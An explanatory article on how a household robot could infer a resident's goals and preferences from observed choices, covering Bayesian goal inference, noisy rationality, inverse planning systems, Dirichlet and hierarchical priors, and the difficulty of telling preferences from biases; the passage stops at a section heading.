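# Learning what a person wants from months of observed choices, and telling preferences from biases

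## What the robot is trying to learn

A person's choices are evidence of what they want. Working backwards from the choices to the wants is an old problem in economics and a newer one in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, where it matters for any machine that has to help someone without asking at every step. A household robot gives the problem a concrete form. The robot has watched one resident for some months, and at eight in the evening it must decide what to bring: tea, coffee or water to drink, and fruit or crisps to eat. Over the last hundred evenings the resident drank tea on 60, water on 30 and coffee on 10, and ate crisps on 70 and fruit on 30. (The household and its numbers are illustrations, not data.)

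Those counts predict tonight's choice fairly well, but they are a weaker guide to the resident's tastes because they also reflect habits, false beliefs and moments of temptation.

### Goals, preferences and the gap between choosing and valuing

A *goal* is what the person is trying to achieve at the moment, such as getting a cup of tea. A *preference* is a lasting ranking of outcomes by how much the person values them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, make much the same distinction between general preferences, which hold across situations, and goals, which a person forms anew in each situation. The resident may want coffee tonight because a long film is about to start, but still rank tea above coffee as an evening drink.

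The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "someone prefers X to Y". It also warns against confusing goods with the results people get from them. Whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Similarly, if the resident chooses tea mainly because they want something hot, hot water with lemon might do just as well, but a robot that had recorded only a preference for tea would miss this.

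For calculations, a *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person ranks higher. This assumes that the person's preferences don't run in a circle. If a resident prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no three numbers can reproduce that ranking. The encyclopedia gives examples of how real people might come to have such circular preferences, though economists in particular have tended to regard them as irrational.

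A *choice model* is the assumed rule that turns a person's utilities and beliefs into actions, including mistaken ones. A resident who prefers fruit may take crisps because they wrongly believe that the fruit bowl is empty, and a choice model that leaves out beliefs would lead the robot to infer that they prefer crisps. Some mistakes are random slips, but others come from a *bias*, a systematic gap between what a person chooses and what their preferences favour. For example, a resident might take crisps whenever they are tired, even though they would rather have fruit. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) object that methods for learning preferences usually treat departures from the best choice as random noise, although people's departures are more systematic. Such methods can wrongly infer that someone does not want an option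 when they keep passing it over because of a bias.

A *habit* is an action set off by a familiar cue. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes habits as heavily practised behaviours that a person performs without the goal in mind. The resident may fill the kettle because the eight o'clock news has started, and then there is strictly no goal for the robot to recognise. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) note in *The evaluation of devaluation* that habits can also persist after their results lose value. Not every habit is a bias, though. As long as the resident prefers tea, the cue and the preference lead to the same action. They differ when the resident keeps filling the kettle even though tea is no longer worth having, perhaps because it now keeps the resident awake.

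### Where the idea comes from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference through choice alone. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands describes the core of the resulting theory, *revealed preference*, as a demand for consistency. Someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. The resident fails this test by choosing different snacks on two evenings when both were available. The definition also leaves no room for bias, because a preference defined as a pattern of choice cannot differ from what the person chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely declined to go as far as Samuelson, and a psychological interpretation of preference now seems to dominate the field.

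AI researchers took up the problem through reinforcement learning, which ordinarily starts from a reward function that scores what happens and searches for behaviour that scores well. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked in the other direction, starting from observed behaviour, which they assumed was optimal, and looking for the reward function. They first characterised all the reward functions that would make the same behaviour optimal, so they allowed for several answers from the start. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to calculate a probability for each candidate reward function. In cognitive science, Baker and colleagues proposed that people understand one another through *inverse planning*. An observer has a rough model of how someone with a given goal would act, and uses it to infer the goal from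 the actions. They tested this on participants who watched shapes move through simple mazes and judged where each was heading.

### Bayes' rule

The probabilistic versions of this inference share one piece of arithmetic. Take each possible explanation, start from how probable it was beforehand, and multiply by how probable it makes the thing just observed. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For goals, Bayes' rule reads:

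P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the robot sees today's actions. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The result on the left is the *posterior*. The denominator, the *marginal likelihood*, is the probability of the actions averaged over all goals, each weighted by its prior.

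Suppose the robot takes its drink counts as the prior: 60% tea, 30% water and 10% coffee. At eight, the resident fills the kettle. Someone who wants tea or coffee does this nine times in ten, and someone who wants water does it one time in ten. Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of filling the kettle gives 0.54 for tea, 0.09 for coffee and 0.03 for water. Dividing each by their sum, 0.66, gives about 82% for tea, 14% for coffee and just under 5% for water. Seeing the kettle filled makes water unlikely, but the odds of tea to coffee are still six to one, as in the prior.

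### Noisy rationality

The kettle likelihoods came from nowhere in particular. To get likelihoods from utilities the robot needs a choice model, and the commonest one that tolerates mistakes is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

The probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is the option's utility and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Dividing each option's exponential by the sum over all the options gives the probabilities. If crisps have a utility 1 higher than fruit and β = 1, the exponentials are in the ratio 2.72 to 1, so the resident takes crisps 73% of the time. With the same gap in utility and β = 3, the resident takes crisps 95% of the time. When β = 0, both options are equally likely whatever their utilities.

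The choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding ten to the utility of both snacks doesn't change them. The formula multiplies β by the difference in utility, so choices between the two snacks can't reveal either one separately. A careless chooser with a strong preference can pick each snack just as often as a careful chooser with a mild one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the version for multi-step decisions, where U(a) becomes the long-run value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards.

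Some allowance for noise is hard to avoid. If the robot assumed perfect choices, one evening of fruit with crisps in reach would rule out every utility function that ranked crisps highest, and one evening of crisps would do the same for fruit. The only hypothesis left would be that the resident doesn't care which they eat. Noisy rationality can explain the mixed record, but it makes the strong assumption that, for any β above zero, the option a person chooses most often from a fixed menu is the one they value most.

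### From one choice to a preference

With a choice model in hand, the robot can apply Bayes' rule to utility functions instead of goals. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, write it with u for a complete assignment of utilities:

P(u | choice, options) = P(choice | u, options) × P(u) / P(choice | options)

A single choice can provide little information about what a person wants. In one of the paper's worked examples, someone picks sweet X over sweets A and B. Each sweet has a utility of either 1 (with 60% prior probability) or 2 (with 40%), which makes eight possible assignments. If the person is modeled as noisily rational with β fixed at 1, the choice raises the probability that X has utility 2 from 40% to about 56%.

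Other choices are less informative still. A person with almost any tastes would probably take a bag of four sweets over a bag of one, so the likelihood of that choice nearly equals its marginal likelihood and the posterior barely moves from the prior. In the extreme case, the resident eats crisps because there is nothing else in the kitchen. That choice has probability one under every utility function, so the robot learns nothing about what the resident values.

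Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They gave 85 undergraduates 47 choices by hypothetical people and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. When the items were sweets, the full Bayesian model's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the average human ranking. The correlation was −0.51 for a version that used only the likelihood, largely because it didn't account for other explanations for a choice, such as the absence of any alternative. The experiment is good evidence about human intuition, but it can't show that the intuition is correct, because the choosers were hypothetical and had no real preferences to check against.

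### Two priors that are easy to confuse

Each version of Bayes' rule begins with a different prior. The *goal prior* is the probability the robot gives each goal before it sees today's actions, and it describes what the resident tends to pursue. The *preference prior* is the probability the robot gives each possible utility function before it sees new evidence, and it describes what the resident may value.

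The goal prior and the preference prior respond differently to the same event. If the coffee runs out, the goal prior for making coffee at home should drop to nearly zero, but the preference prior should stay where it was, because the resident likes coffee as much as before. Baker and colleagues make their goal prior conditional on the environment so that it covers only goals the person could achieve there. Similarly, suppose the fruit bowl was empty on 20 of the hundred evenings and the resident ate crisps on all 20. A forecast should count those evenings in full, provided that the bowl will go on being empty about as often. An estimate of preference should exclude them, which leaves 50 evenings of crisps out of 80, or about 63%.

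Even with both snacks available every evening, we need a choice model to infer "values crisps more" from "usually eats crisps". Without one, we can still reasonably predict crisps tomorrow from a record of crisps on 70% of evenings, as long as the household carries on as before. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the best-fitting utility gap for that record is 0.85 in favour of crisps (the natural logarithm of 70/30).

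In a different choice model, the resident reaches without thinking for the open packet beside the chair on 60 evenings out of a hundred and chooses by noisy rationality on the other 40. To reach 70 evenings of crisps, they need to pick crisps on only 10 of those 40. They pick fruit on the other 30, which at β = 1 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 in favour of fruit. Both models forecast crisps on 70% of evenings, but they imply different preferences between the two snacks. More evenings of the same kind would not show which model is right, because behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a bias.

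### When a forecast is enough

How much this disagreement matters depends on the robot's job. *Plan recognition* means inferring a person's goal and next steps from the actions seen so far, and for this job prediction is often enough. If the resident has filled the kettle and the robot fetches a cup and the milk, it needs to predict the next few minutes correctly but has little need to know why the resident drinks tea. Habits don't get in the way here and may even help, since habitual behaviour is regular. Skalse and Abate similarly say that when a system only imitates a demonstrator, the reward function it learns need not match the person's true intentions, as long as it helps the system copy the person's behaviour.

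*Value learning* has to go further, because its purpose is to act on what the person values. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value. The robot faces a milder form of the problem when the resident asks it to do the weekly shopping. If it buys crisps and fruit in a ratio of seven to three, it reproduces the record of the resident's choices. That basket is reasonable under the first choice model, but under the second, the robot has restocked the crisps beside the chair for someone who takes fruit three times out of four when they stop to choose.

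## Recognising the goal behind today's actions

The robot can work out which drink to bring at eight o'clock by running plan recognition as a loop. It lists the candidate goals and gives each a prior probability. Whenever the resident acts, it applies Bayes' rule and uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the next action.

Suppose the robot has just arrived and has no record of this resident. It starts from a *uniform prior*, which gives tea, coffee and water a probability of one third each. The resident opens the cupboard that holds the kettle. In this invented kitchen, someone who wants tea or coffee opens it half the time, since they could also boil water in a pan, and someone who wants water opens it one time in ten. Multiplying each likelihood by one third and rescaling gives about 0.45 for tea, 0.45 for coffee and 0.09 for water.

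Water is now unlikely, but the robot is no closer to telling tea from coffee. An action shifts the odds between two goals only if it is more likely under one than the other, and here the likelihoods are equal. Suppose the resident then reaches for the tea tin, which has a probability of 0.6 under tea and 0.05 under the other two goals. The same calculation gives 91% for tea, 8% for coffee and under 2% for water.

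### Likelihoods from the cost of plans

A designer can't write down a likelihood for every action in a house. Most early systems relied on a library of known plans for each goal. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a *planner*, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*.

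For each goal G, the planner runs twice. One run looks for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the other looks for the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood depends on the difference between the two costs:

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

As in noisy rationality, β sets how strongly the person favours the cheaper course. An action counts in favour of a goal when avoiding it would make the plan dearer. (*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) writes the difference the other way round, so there a larger value favours the goal.)

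The figures for the kettle cupboard fit this formula. If the pan and the kettle have the same cost for a tea drinker, Δ is zero and the likelihood is 0.5. For someone who wants water, the cupboard is a detour, and with β = 1 a detour with a cost of 2.2 gives a likelihood of 0.1. If the pan were dirty and washing it added 2 to the cost of avoiding the kettle, the likelihood under either the tea or the coffee goal would rise to 0.88.

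One of the paper's examples shows why the planner has to run twice. An agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. Three possible goals lie above it, one of them directly overhead. Moving up starts a shortest path to all three, so that move alone doesn't distinguish between them. A shortest path to either of the other two goals could also start sideways, but starting sideways would make the path to the goal directly overhead longer. The goal overhead therefore gets the highest probability.

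Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions, so it made no allowance for inefficiency. When an agent took an indirect route across a grid towards one of six goals, the 2009 method would have ruled out all six. The 2010 method ranked them instead, and by the eleventh step it had identified the right one.

The researchers tested the method on six sets of problems, always with equal priors. In the kitchen problems, the candidate goals were breakfast, lunch and dinner, and the program was given only which objects a simulated cook took and which appliances the cook used. With a tenth of these actions, it ranked the true goal first or tied for first in 88% of problems, and with half or more it always did. Even with all the observable actions, though, an average of about 1.5 of the three meals shared first place. A planner that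 stopped at the first plan it found did as well on this measure as one that guaranteed an optimal plan, and took under two seconds per problem instead of one to eight minutes.

The formula has a known inaccuracy because it compares only the best plan on each side. If there were four equally good ways to make tea and only one used the kettle cupboard, the formula would still give 0.5, whereas counting the plans would give 0.25. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the resident and the observer know the full starting situation. The second assumption fails if the resident wrongly believes the tea tin is full. Even so, *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still takes the 2009 and 2010 papers as its starting point.

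### People who plan only a few steps ahead

A resident may fill the kettle, find the tea tin empty, and put the kettle away. The cost formula cannot handle this case. With no tea in the house, no plan leads to tea, so both costs are infinite and their difference is undefined.

Noisy rationality treats each mistake as a slip by someone who has already worked out the best route. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models mistakes in the planning itself. Its method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), assumes that a person plans a limited and partly random number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. While planning, the person considers a possible next state s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the distance covered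 so far plus a rough estimate of the distance left, and γ sets how random the search is.

SIPS tracks such a person with a *particle filter*, a collection of weighted guesses. Each guess pairs a goal with a partial plan the person might be following. After each new observation, SIPS raises the weight of the guesses that match it and lowers the weight of those that don't. It occasionally drops the guesses with the lowest weights, and it can bring back a discarded goal that later becomes plausible. SIPS extends a guessed plan only when the person's behaviour has gone past the end of it. A method that assumes optimal behaviour must first compute the best course of action for every goal.

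The researchers tried this on Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze game in which each key opens one door and the player wants one of three gems. In one scene the player uses a key on the first door towards the blue gem without realising that the route needs two more keys, and so can never reach it. SIPS still infers that the player wants the blue gem. In another scene the player turns back for a forgotten key. An alternative method based on noisy rationality kept favouring the wrong gem after the player had turned back, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely mistake.

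Over ten such scenes, SIPS's probabilities correlated with the average human judgment at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the rival. Only eight people gave judgments, and agreement with them doesn't show that SIPS was right. In games that five people played, SIPS's top guess among three gems was correct 79% of the time at the three-quarter point. This suggests that the model of planning is useful even though nobody plans exactly as it assumes. However, it covers only limited foresight, and a lasting bias, such as taking crisps whenever tired, would need its own model.

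### Adding words to actions

Even a better model of planning can't separate goals that call for the same actions, but a few words from the resident might. Suppose the resident opens the kettle cupboard and then asks the robot for milk. If they ask for milk one time in five when making tea, but one time in fifty when they want coffee or water, treating the request as one more observation raises the probability of tea from 45% to 89%.

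*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that combines evidence from a person's words and actions. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the assistant, and that an instruction mentions a few steps of it. A large language model, a system trained to predict text, estimates how likely the person's words would be if they had those steps in mind. CLIPS multiplies this by the likelihood of the person's actions. It does not count its own actions as evidence, because an assistant that had stood still so far might otherwise conclude that the person's goal required no help.

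The test was a version of Doors, Keys & Gems with four gems and an assistant who could fetch keys and open doors. In each of 30 problems, the player made some moves and gave one instruction, such as asking for a red key when there were three. Each gem had a prior probability of 0.25. The gem the player wanted received an average probability of 0.31 from actions alone, 0.55 from the instruction alone and 0.74 from both. Human judges who saw the same scenes gave it 0.67.

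On these problems, actions alone hardly improved on a guess, partly because the researchers deliberately varied how much the actions and the instruction revealed. A perfect score was also impossible, since some scenes did not contain enough information to single out one gem. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's model for text and images, scored 0.29, but we can infer little about current models from one that old.

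The robot can sometimes help before it has identified the person's goal. CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. In one problem it unlocked a door that led to two possible gems rather than a door that led to only one. The home assistant in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) behaves similarly. When it infers that someone wants plates but not which table they are for, it hands the plates to the person. Similarly, with tea and coffee each at 45%, the robot could fetch a mug.

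### Goals that are not on the list

So far the robot has chosen from a fixed list of goals. If the resident opens the kettle cupboard to fill a hot-water bottle, the probabilities of tea, coffee and water must still add up to one, so the robot arrives at 45% for tea as before. Suppose the resident then fetches the hot-water bottle, an action with a likelihood of 0.001 under each of the three drinks. Because the likelihoods are equal, the probabilities don't change. The only warning that the real goal is missing from the list is the low marginal likelihood, now 0.001, which the robot discards when it rescales the probabilities.

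*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers a person's goals from conversation. Its list of possible goals includes an "Unspecified" entry. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be from someone with each named goal and from someone with no stated goal. If the "Unspecified" entry explains the words best, this serves as a warning that the list may be missing the person's goal, and the system proposes new ones.

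An observer can also guess a person's goal from what the person has already done, as when a boiled kettle suggests tea. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, using a game in which observers guess the word that someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Once "ink" is in place, "pink" comes to mind. It may still come to mind if the player then puts a T on top of the P, but that move makes little sense for someone spelling "pink", because it covers a letter they need. Their model generates guesses from partial words, then uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the player's moves irrational. It also corrects for how readily each word comes to mind, so that a goal isn't judged more probable just because it is easy to think of.

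In 16 rounds with 100 participants, the model matched people's guesses slightly better than an exact calculation over every word the blocks could spell, with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 against 0.31. It was also about as accurate as the exact calculation, which had to consider between 145 and 807 words, and used a fraction of the computation.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, 2026) apply similar reasoning to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model updates the list of possible goals as the scene changes, for example adding "put food in the oven" once the oven is open. The system then compares the person's steering with the movements each goal would require. If no goal fits, it returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 users, the system reduced the time people spent steering and increased their satisfaction.

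### When to ask

A household robot could also ask what the resident wants, although frequent questions would defeat the purpose of having it watch. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit rule for when a question is worth the interruption. Its system, BALI, cooks with a person, and the two take turns. The person starts with a loose request, such as something sweet and healthy, and a language model keeps a ranked list of possible dishes, adding and removing some as the cooking proceeds.

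BALI measures its uncertainty by *entropy*, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g). Entropy is zero when one goal has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n goals are equally probable. The robot asks a question when

H > C(t) × log n

Here C(t) is the cost of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls linearly to a minimum. Dividing both sides by log n shows that the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, is greater than the current cost.

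The entropy is 85% of its maximum after the resident opens the kettle cupboard and 31% after they reach for the tea tin. Suppose the penalty for interrupting falls from 1 to 0.5 over the ten minutes since the robot's last question. The robot would ask after the resident opens the cupboard if at least three minutes had passed, but it would never ask after they reach for the tea tin.

To choose a question, BALI estimates how much entropy would remain after each possible answer and picks the question with the lowest average. When tea and coffee are equally likely, asking "Would you like tea?" would reduce the entropy from 0.93 to an average of about 0.25. Asking "Hot or cold?" would leave 0.63, because the answer would probably be "hot" and the robot would still have to work out whether the person wanted tea or coffee. For simplicity, BALI assumes that every answer is equally likely. This would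 lower the estimate for "Hot or cold?" to 0.35, making the question look more useful than it is.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the system did not have the list of 30 recipes. When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was correct at 57.5% of time steps. With an average of 1.94 questions per session, this rose to 75% or 79%, depending on the language model. A small language model without BALI's planning was correct at 56% of time steps, so nearly all of the improvement in the top guess came from asking questions. But even without questions, the planning cut the number of unnecessary steps per session from about 13 to 5.

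The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, so these results don't show how BALI would cope with the muddled plans that SIPS was built for. The trials with a physical robot involved only three people, all from the research group, and the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step. The rule also measures entropy only over the goals on the list. If the person wanted a hot-water bottle and that goal wasn't listed, a robot that was confident the goal was tea would not ask.

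### What a uniform prior costs

Ramírez and Geffner's tests, the SIPS accuracy tests and the CLIPS tests all gave every goal the same prior probability. The probability that a resident wants tea then depends on how the list divides the goals. If black, green and mint tea are separate entries alongside coffee and water, tea starts at 60%, compared with 33% if it is a single entry. Seeing the resident open the kettle cupboard raises it to 71% rather than 45%. This matters more when a language model writes the list, because the resident's chance of wanting tea should not depend on how many kinds of tea the model happens to name.

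A uniform prior also ignores past evenings. With a prior based on the resident's earlier counts (60 evenings of tea, 30 of water and 10 of coffee), the same cupboard door would give 79% for tea, 13% for coffee and 8% for water, whereas the uniform prior leaves tea and coffee tied. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) proposes learning such a prior from the person's preferences.

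The record would be most useful before the resident has done anything, because the robot then has only its prior. Puig and colleagues' assistant starts each task without knowing the goal, so at first it can only watch. With a uniform prior, the household robot is in the same position every evening. Even if the resident has had tea every night for a month, at five to eight the robot has no more reason to put out a teacup than a water glass.

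## Updating the prior from one day to the next

The simplest replacement for a uniform prior is a count of the resident's past choices. Suppose on the first 30 of the hundred evenings the robot saw the resident drink tea 18 times, coffee 9 times and water 3 times. It could use the raw proportions (60%, 30% and 10%) as its goal prior, but these work badly when the record is short. After a single evening of tea, coffee would have a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

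### Counting with a Dirichlet prior

A *Dirichlet prior* avoids this problem. It is a probability distribution over the resident's long-run proportions, and its parameters work like evenings counted in advance. With parameters (1, 1, 1), every mix of tea, coffee and water is equally likely at the start, and the robot calculates as if it had already seen each drink once. If αᵢ is the starting count for drink i and nᵢ is the number of evenings on which the resident drank it, the probability of drink i on the next evening is

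P(i) = (αᵢ + nᵢ) / (Σα + Σn)

After the 30 evenings this gives 19/33 for tea, 10/33 for coffee and 4/33 for water, or 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. When the resident opens the kettle cupboard, the robot multiplies these by the same likelihoods as before (0.5, 0.5 and 0.1) and gets 0.64 for tea, 0.34 for coffee and 0.03 for water. With a uniform prior, tea and coffee were tied at 0.45.

If the resident then drinks tea, the robot adds one to the tea count, and tomorrow's prior for tea becomes 20/34, or 59%. Tomorrow's prior has to describe how often the resident wants each drink, so the robot should not reuse tonight's posterior. By the end of the evening that posterior is close to 100% for tea, but it describes only what the resident wanted tonight.

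Each new evening changes the probabilities less as the record grows. The first evening of tea raises its probability from 33% to 50%, whereas the nineteenth raises it by about one percentage point. How the list divides the goals also matters less. Splitting tea into black, green and mint nearly doubled its probability under the uniform prior. After 30 evenings, with a starting count of one for each entry, tea has a probability of 60% if it is split into three entries and 58% if it is a single entry.

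A fixed list of goals still leaves out the hot-water bottle. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, use a *Dirichlet process*, which always reserves some probability for a new option. After N observations, an option seen n times has a probability of n/(N + α), and a new option has a probability of α/(N + α). With α = 1, the robot would still assign a probability of about 3% to an unlisted goal after 30 evenings.

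The researchers applied this to warehouse workers who collect items on the way to a destination. In their first experiment, 29 people watched eight routes for each job and worked out which lists of items the worker had been given. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.97 with the share of people who chose each list, compared with 0.64 for a version that analysed each route separately. In a second, simulated experiment, a helper fetched items for a worker using the lists it had learned. After seeing only a few routes, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the true lists. However, the simulated workers always took the best route, so the task was easier than helping a real person.

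### When nobody confirms the goal

The robot can't always see how the evening ends. Suppose that on the thirty-first evening the resident opens the kettle cupboard and then closes the kitchen door. The robot can add *fractional counts*, dividing a count of one among the goals in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It adds 0.64 to tea, 0.34 to coffee and 0.03 to water, and the prior hardly changes.

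A cruder method treats the best guess as certain and adds 1 to the tea count. If the next 29 evenings go the same way, the tea count rises to 49 while the coffee count stays at 10. The odds of tea to coffee go from about two to one to about five to one because the robot has counted its own guesses as evidence, although it has seen nothing that distinguishes tea from coffee. With fractional counts, the odds would stay at 19 to 10.

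Fractional counts can still make the robot overconfident. If it saw nothing one evening, it would divide that evening's count in the same proportions as the prior. This would leave the proportions unchanged but raise the total from 33 to 34, so later evenings would have slightly less influence. The robot should leave such evenings out.

The robot can also revise its earlier guesses using *expectation maximisation* (EM), which calculates fractional counts from the current proportions, recalculates the proportions from those counts, and repeats both steps until the proportions settle. If the resident drank coffee on most of the evenings that the robot can confirm, EM will also assign more of the unconfirmed evenings to coffee.

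Liao, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines*, used EM to learn one person's travel habits from 30 days of unlabelled GPS readings. Their system treated any place where the person spent more than an hour in total as a possible goal, which gave six places: home, work, a grocery shop and three friends' houses. It then estimated how often the person went from each place to each of the others, how they travelled and which way they turned at each junction, smoothing all the estimates with Dirichlet priors.

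The researchers tested the system on the next 30 days. At the start of a trip, when it had only its prior, it predicted the destination with an average accuracy of 66%. This rose to 75% a quarter of the way through the trip, 82% at the halfway point and 98% at three quarters. A simpler model that used only the sequence of past destinations scored 69% throughout, because it could not use evidence from the journey itself. The data came from only one person, so the figures are weak evidence of how predictable other people are, but they show how a system can combine a learned prior with the day's actions.

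### Adding context

A single set of counts can hide how a person's choices depend on the situation. Suppose a friend visited on 6 of the 30 evenings, and the resident drank coffee on 5 of those 6 and tea on the other. On the 24 evenings alone, the resident drank tea 17 times, coffee 4 times and water 3 times. If the robot keeps separate counts for the two situations, each starting from (1, 1, 1), its prior for coffee is 67% when the friend is there and 19% when the resident is alone.

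The robot could also keep separate counts for each hour or weekday, but each set of counts would soon cover too few evenings. Seven weekdays, each with and without the friend, make 14 sets with an average of about two evenings in each. One solution is to start every set from the resident's overall proportions and give those proportions the weight of, say, five evenings. Coffee then has a probability of 59% when the friend is there. In a new situation, such as a visit from two friends, the probability of coffee starts at the overall 30%.

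The GPS system used the person's previous destination as context, along with the location of their car, since they could only drive if the car was nearby. The simpler model used the last two destinations, which may explain its small lead (69% to 66%) at the start of a trip.

### Starting from other people's records

The robot can use the same method to learn from other households. In a *hierarchical prior*, the population supplies the starting point, and the individual's own record gradually outweighs it:

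P(i) = (m × qᵢ + nᵢ) / (m + n)

Here qᵢ is the average proportion for drink i across the population, n is the number of evenings the robot has spent with this resident, and m is the number of evenings of observation that the population average counts as. Suppose people in other homes drink tea on 50% of evenings, water on 30% and coffee on 20%, and m = 10. The robot uses those figures as its estimates on the first evening. After 30 evenings, its estimates are 57.5% for tea, 15% for water and 27.5% for coffee. The resident's record then has 75% of the weight, and after 100 evenings it will have 91%.

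The value of m should depend on how much people differ. If nearly everyone drinks tea about half the time, the average is a good guide to a new resident and m should be large. If some people drink it every night and others never do, m should be small. A poor choice of m causes the largest errors for unusual people. For a resident who never drinks tea, the robot's prior for tea after 30 evenings would be 12.5% with m = 10 but 38% with m = 100.

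Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that robots that adapt their behaviour using population data often assume an "average" user, which can obscure individual differences and reproduce biases in the data. Observed choices gradually correct a hierarchical prior, but the people who differ most from the average still get the worst help in the first few weeks.

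### From counts to shared utility weights

Drink counts can't tell the robot whether the resident would like a drink they have never had. For this it has to learn what the resident values about drinks, which means updating the preference prior as well as the goal prior. It can describe each option by features such as warmth and caffeine, and give each feature a weight. An option's utility is then the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. If w stands for a complete set of weights, Bayes' rule gives

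P(w | choices) ∝ P(w) × P(choice 1 | w, options 1) × P(choice 2 | w, options 2) × …

The robot can carry this posterior over from one day to the next because it treats the weights as lasting. The choices can also come from different tasks, as long as the same features matter in all of them.

Suppose the robot considers two sets of weights equally likely. In one, warmth adds 2 to a drink's utility and caffeine adds nothing. In the other, caffeine adds 2 and warmth adds nothing. Choosing tea over water is equally likely under both, so any number of those choices would leave the robot undecided. Then, at lunch, the resident chooses hot water with lemon over cold cola. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, that choice has a probability of 88% if the resident values warmth and 12% if they value caffeine. The robot is now 88% sure that the resident values warmth. If the resident were then offered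 herbal tea or iced coffee, the robot would predict herbal tea with 79% probability, even though neither drink has appeared in the evening record.

Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, separate what a person likes in general from what a particular task requires. For task i, the weights are

ωᵢ = θ + kᵢRᵢ

where θ contains the person's general preferences, Rᵢ is the known reward for completing the task, and kᵢ is how much the person cares about that reward. A robot might know that a neck exercise is supposed to help the neck, for example, but not how much this matters to the person compared with being able to sit down. Because θ is the same for every task, what the robot learns from one exercise can help it predict the next.

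In the researchers' test, four people aged 20 to 24 exercised with a robot about twice a day for a working week. The robot showed them a physical therapist's advice, but they could choose freely from 16 exercises. The system inferred that one person liked standing exercises and back exercises. With data from more sessions, it predicted more accurately how long people would spend exercising in the next one. However, the researchers had no independent measure of what people preferred, and they did not test whether the weights carried over to a different kind of task, such as cooking. The method also produces a single best estimate of the weights rather than a posterior, so it doesn't measure how uncertain that estimate is. Woodworth and colleagues describe an earlier Bayesian method, by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), that treats the rewards for related tasks as draws from a common prior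 and infers both the rewards and the prior.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a more recent system that learns which tasks a person wants help with. It rates each task on 15 demands, such as lifting, bending and reaching overhead, and compares the tasks the person does alone with those they ask a robot to do. The researchers tested it on videos of a person doing housework and ended each test with the vague request "help me with the laundry". If the person had previously asked for help with high shelves, the system most often offered to move a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. If they had asked for help with things near the floor, it offered to pick up a sock. Across three scenarios, at least one of its top two suggestions was suitable in 29 of 30 trials. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so we don't know how well the system would work with someone whose requests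 follow a less obvious pattern.

Shared weights can also spread mistakes. Suppose the resident eats crisps because the packet is beside the chair. A robot that only counts snacks will predict crisps correctly until someone moves the packet. A robot that infers a taste for salty food may change the shopping list and the dinner menu, and further evenings of crisps could make it more confident in that inference.

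### How quickly to forget

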